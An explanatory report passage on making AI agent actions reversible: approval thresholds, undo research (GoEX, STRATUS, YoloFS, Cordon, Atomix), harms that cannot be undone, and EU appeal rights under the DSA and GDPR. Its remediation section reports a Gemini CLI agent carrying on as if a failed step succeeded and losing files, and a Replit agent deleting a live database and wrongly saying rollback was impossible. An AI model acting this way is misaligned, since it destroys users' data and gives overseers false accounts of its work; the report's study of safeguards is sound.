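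An agent can ask for approval less often and show more information each time. If it runs 500 commands a day and only two would change more than 100 items, requiring approval only above 100 items reduces the number of requests from 500 to two. Each request could show the number of items, some examples and whether the change can be undone. Some commands, such as those that delete backups, should always need approval, because a threshold based only on the number of items would miss the deletion of one important file.

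### Research on undo for agents

GoEX was an early attempt to let people judge an agent's actions by their results. A developer could supply an undo for each action, or a language model could write one. For files and databases, the system could first test a model-written undo on a copy. It could also use a database transaction, which groups changes so that the user can keep or discard them together. The paper described a design but did not measure how often the undo actions worked.

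STRATUS tested whether undo helps. Its agents record the state of a cloud service, try a repair and compare the severity of the failure before and after. If the repair has made the failure worse, a separate agent restores the earlier state so the system can try another repair. Using the now outdated model GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 simulated failures. It fixed three when it could retry without undoing failed attempts, and two when it could not retry. The guarantee that a failed repair won't leave the service worse off assumes that nothing else changes the service during a repair and that every undo works perfectly, which is hard to achieve in practice.

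Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Among the reports that showed whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved some permanent loss. The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can undo the changes. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to notice than in a large project.

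Cordon also holds messages and other outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. The researchers wrote 45 tasks that each led an agent to do something harmful. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This result may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers designed these around the risks Cordon addresses. In a separate test of recovery, a standard Git command for restoring files left a median of 73 differences from the original state, while Cordon left none.

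Holding an outgoing action can work better than trying to correct it afterwards. *Atomix* (2026) tested this with real emails and web requests in tasks that failed or were cancelled for five reasons. A system that relied on corrective actions, such as refunds, let unwanted messages out in four of the five situations. One that returned to a saved state and tried again let them out in two, because it could send the same message twice. The paper's own system, Atomix, which holds messages until the task is ready to finish, let none out. Two other systems did equally well, but only after the researchers set them up specifically for email.

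Undoing an agent's change can also erase legitimate edits made after it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, made a legitimate edit afterwards, and then tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring the whole original file erased the later edit in all eight tests. Merging the versions kept the later edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits changed the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

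One paper gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent has permission to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper also sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from those with no effect to those whose effects are irreversible. These labels are still drafts, and when one author reviewed 148 tools with AI help, the ratings matched the labels for only 75. An organisation should therefore test an undo before relying on it.

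The agent that made a mistake may be a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move files to a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but proceeded as if it had succeeded, and lost the files by trying to move them there. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder that did not exist. In another case, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database and reported that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

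### What cannot be undone

Some effects remain even when an organisation fully reverses its action. It can delete a message from its own system, but the recipient may already have read it. A benefit agency can pay arrears, but a family may by then have missed rent, borrowed money at high interest or lost its home. A platform can restore an account that it wrongly banned for child exploitation, but people who heard about the ban may never hear about the correction. Compensation and a written statement that the accusation was false can reduce such harm but not fully undo it.

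*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. Delaying a bulk action also helps. A company that waits an hour before sending 10,000 automated letters can cancel all of them if someone finds a mistake in that time. Someone has to check the letters during the delay, and it must be long enough for them to do so.

### Individual rights and shared errors

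Platforms must also send the statements of reasons required by the Digital Services Act to the users affected. All but the smallest platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that users can also take disputes to independent certified bodies. These bodies can consider removals, suspensions and decisions to leave reported content online, but their rulings do not bind the platform.

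Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows some of them, for example with the person's explicit consent, but that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation may not be able to avoid Article 22 by arguing that an employee approved the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

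These rights help many individuals. The European Commission's figures amount to almost 50 million reversed decisions in two years. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But few people take their complaints to these bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News. Users make roughly 80 million internal appeals a year, or about 3,400 for each of those complaints.

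Individual appeals are a poor way to repair a shared error because they help only the people who appeal. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly suspends 10,000 people, 7% of them appeal, and 90% of the appeals succeed. The platform restores 630 accounts and leaves 9,370 suspended. Having a human review every appeal would help little, because even if all 700 succeeded, 9,300 people would still be suspended. The tribunal appeals in Robodebt had the same weakness.

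Individual complaints can lead to the correction of related errors if someone groups them by cause. If a platform stated the cause in each appeal decision, users, regulators and out-of-court bodies could recognise related cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) says its disputes are starting to reveal patterns of flawed enforcement. For example, the Centre disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods and services. The Centre can do much less about suspensions because, in the vast majority of those cases, platforms do not provide the content it needs to review the decision.
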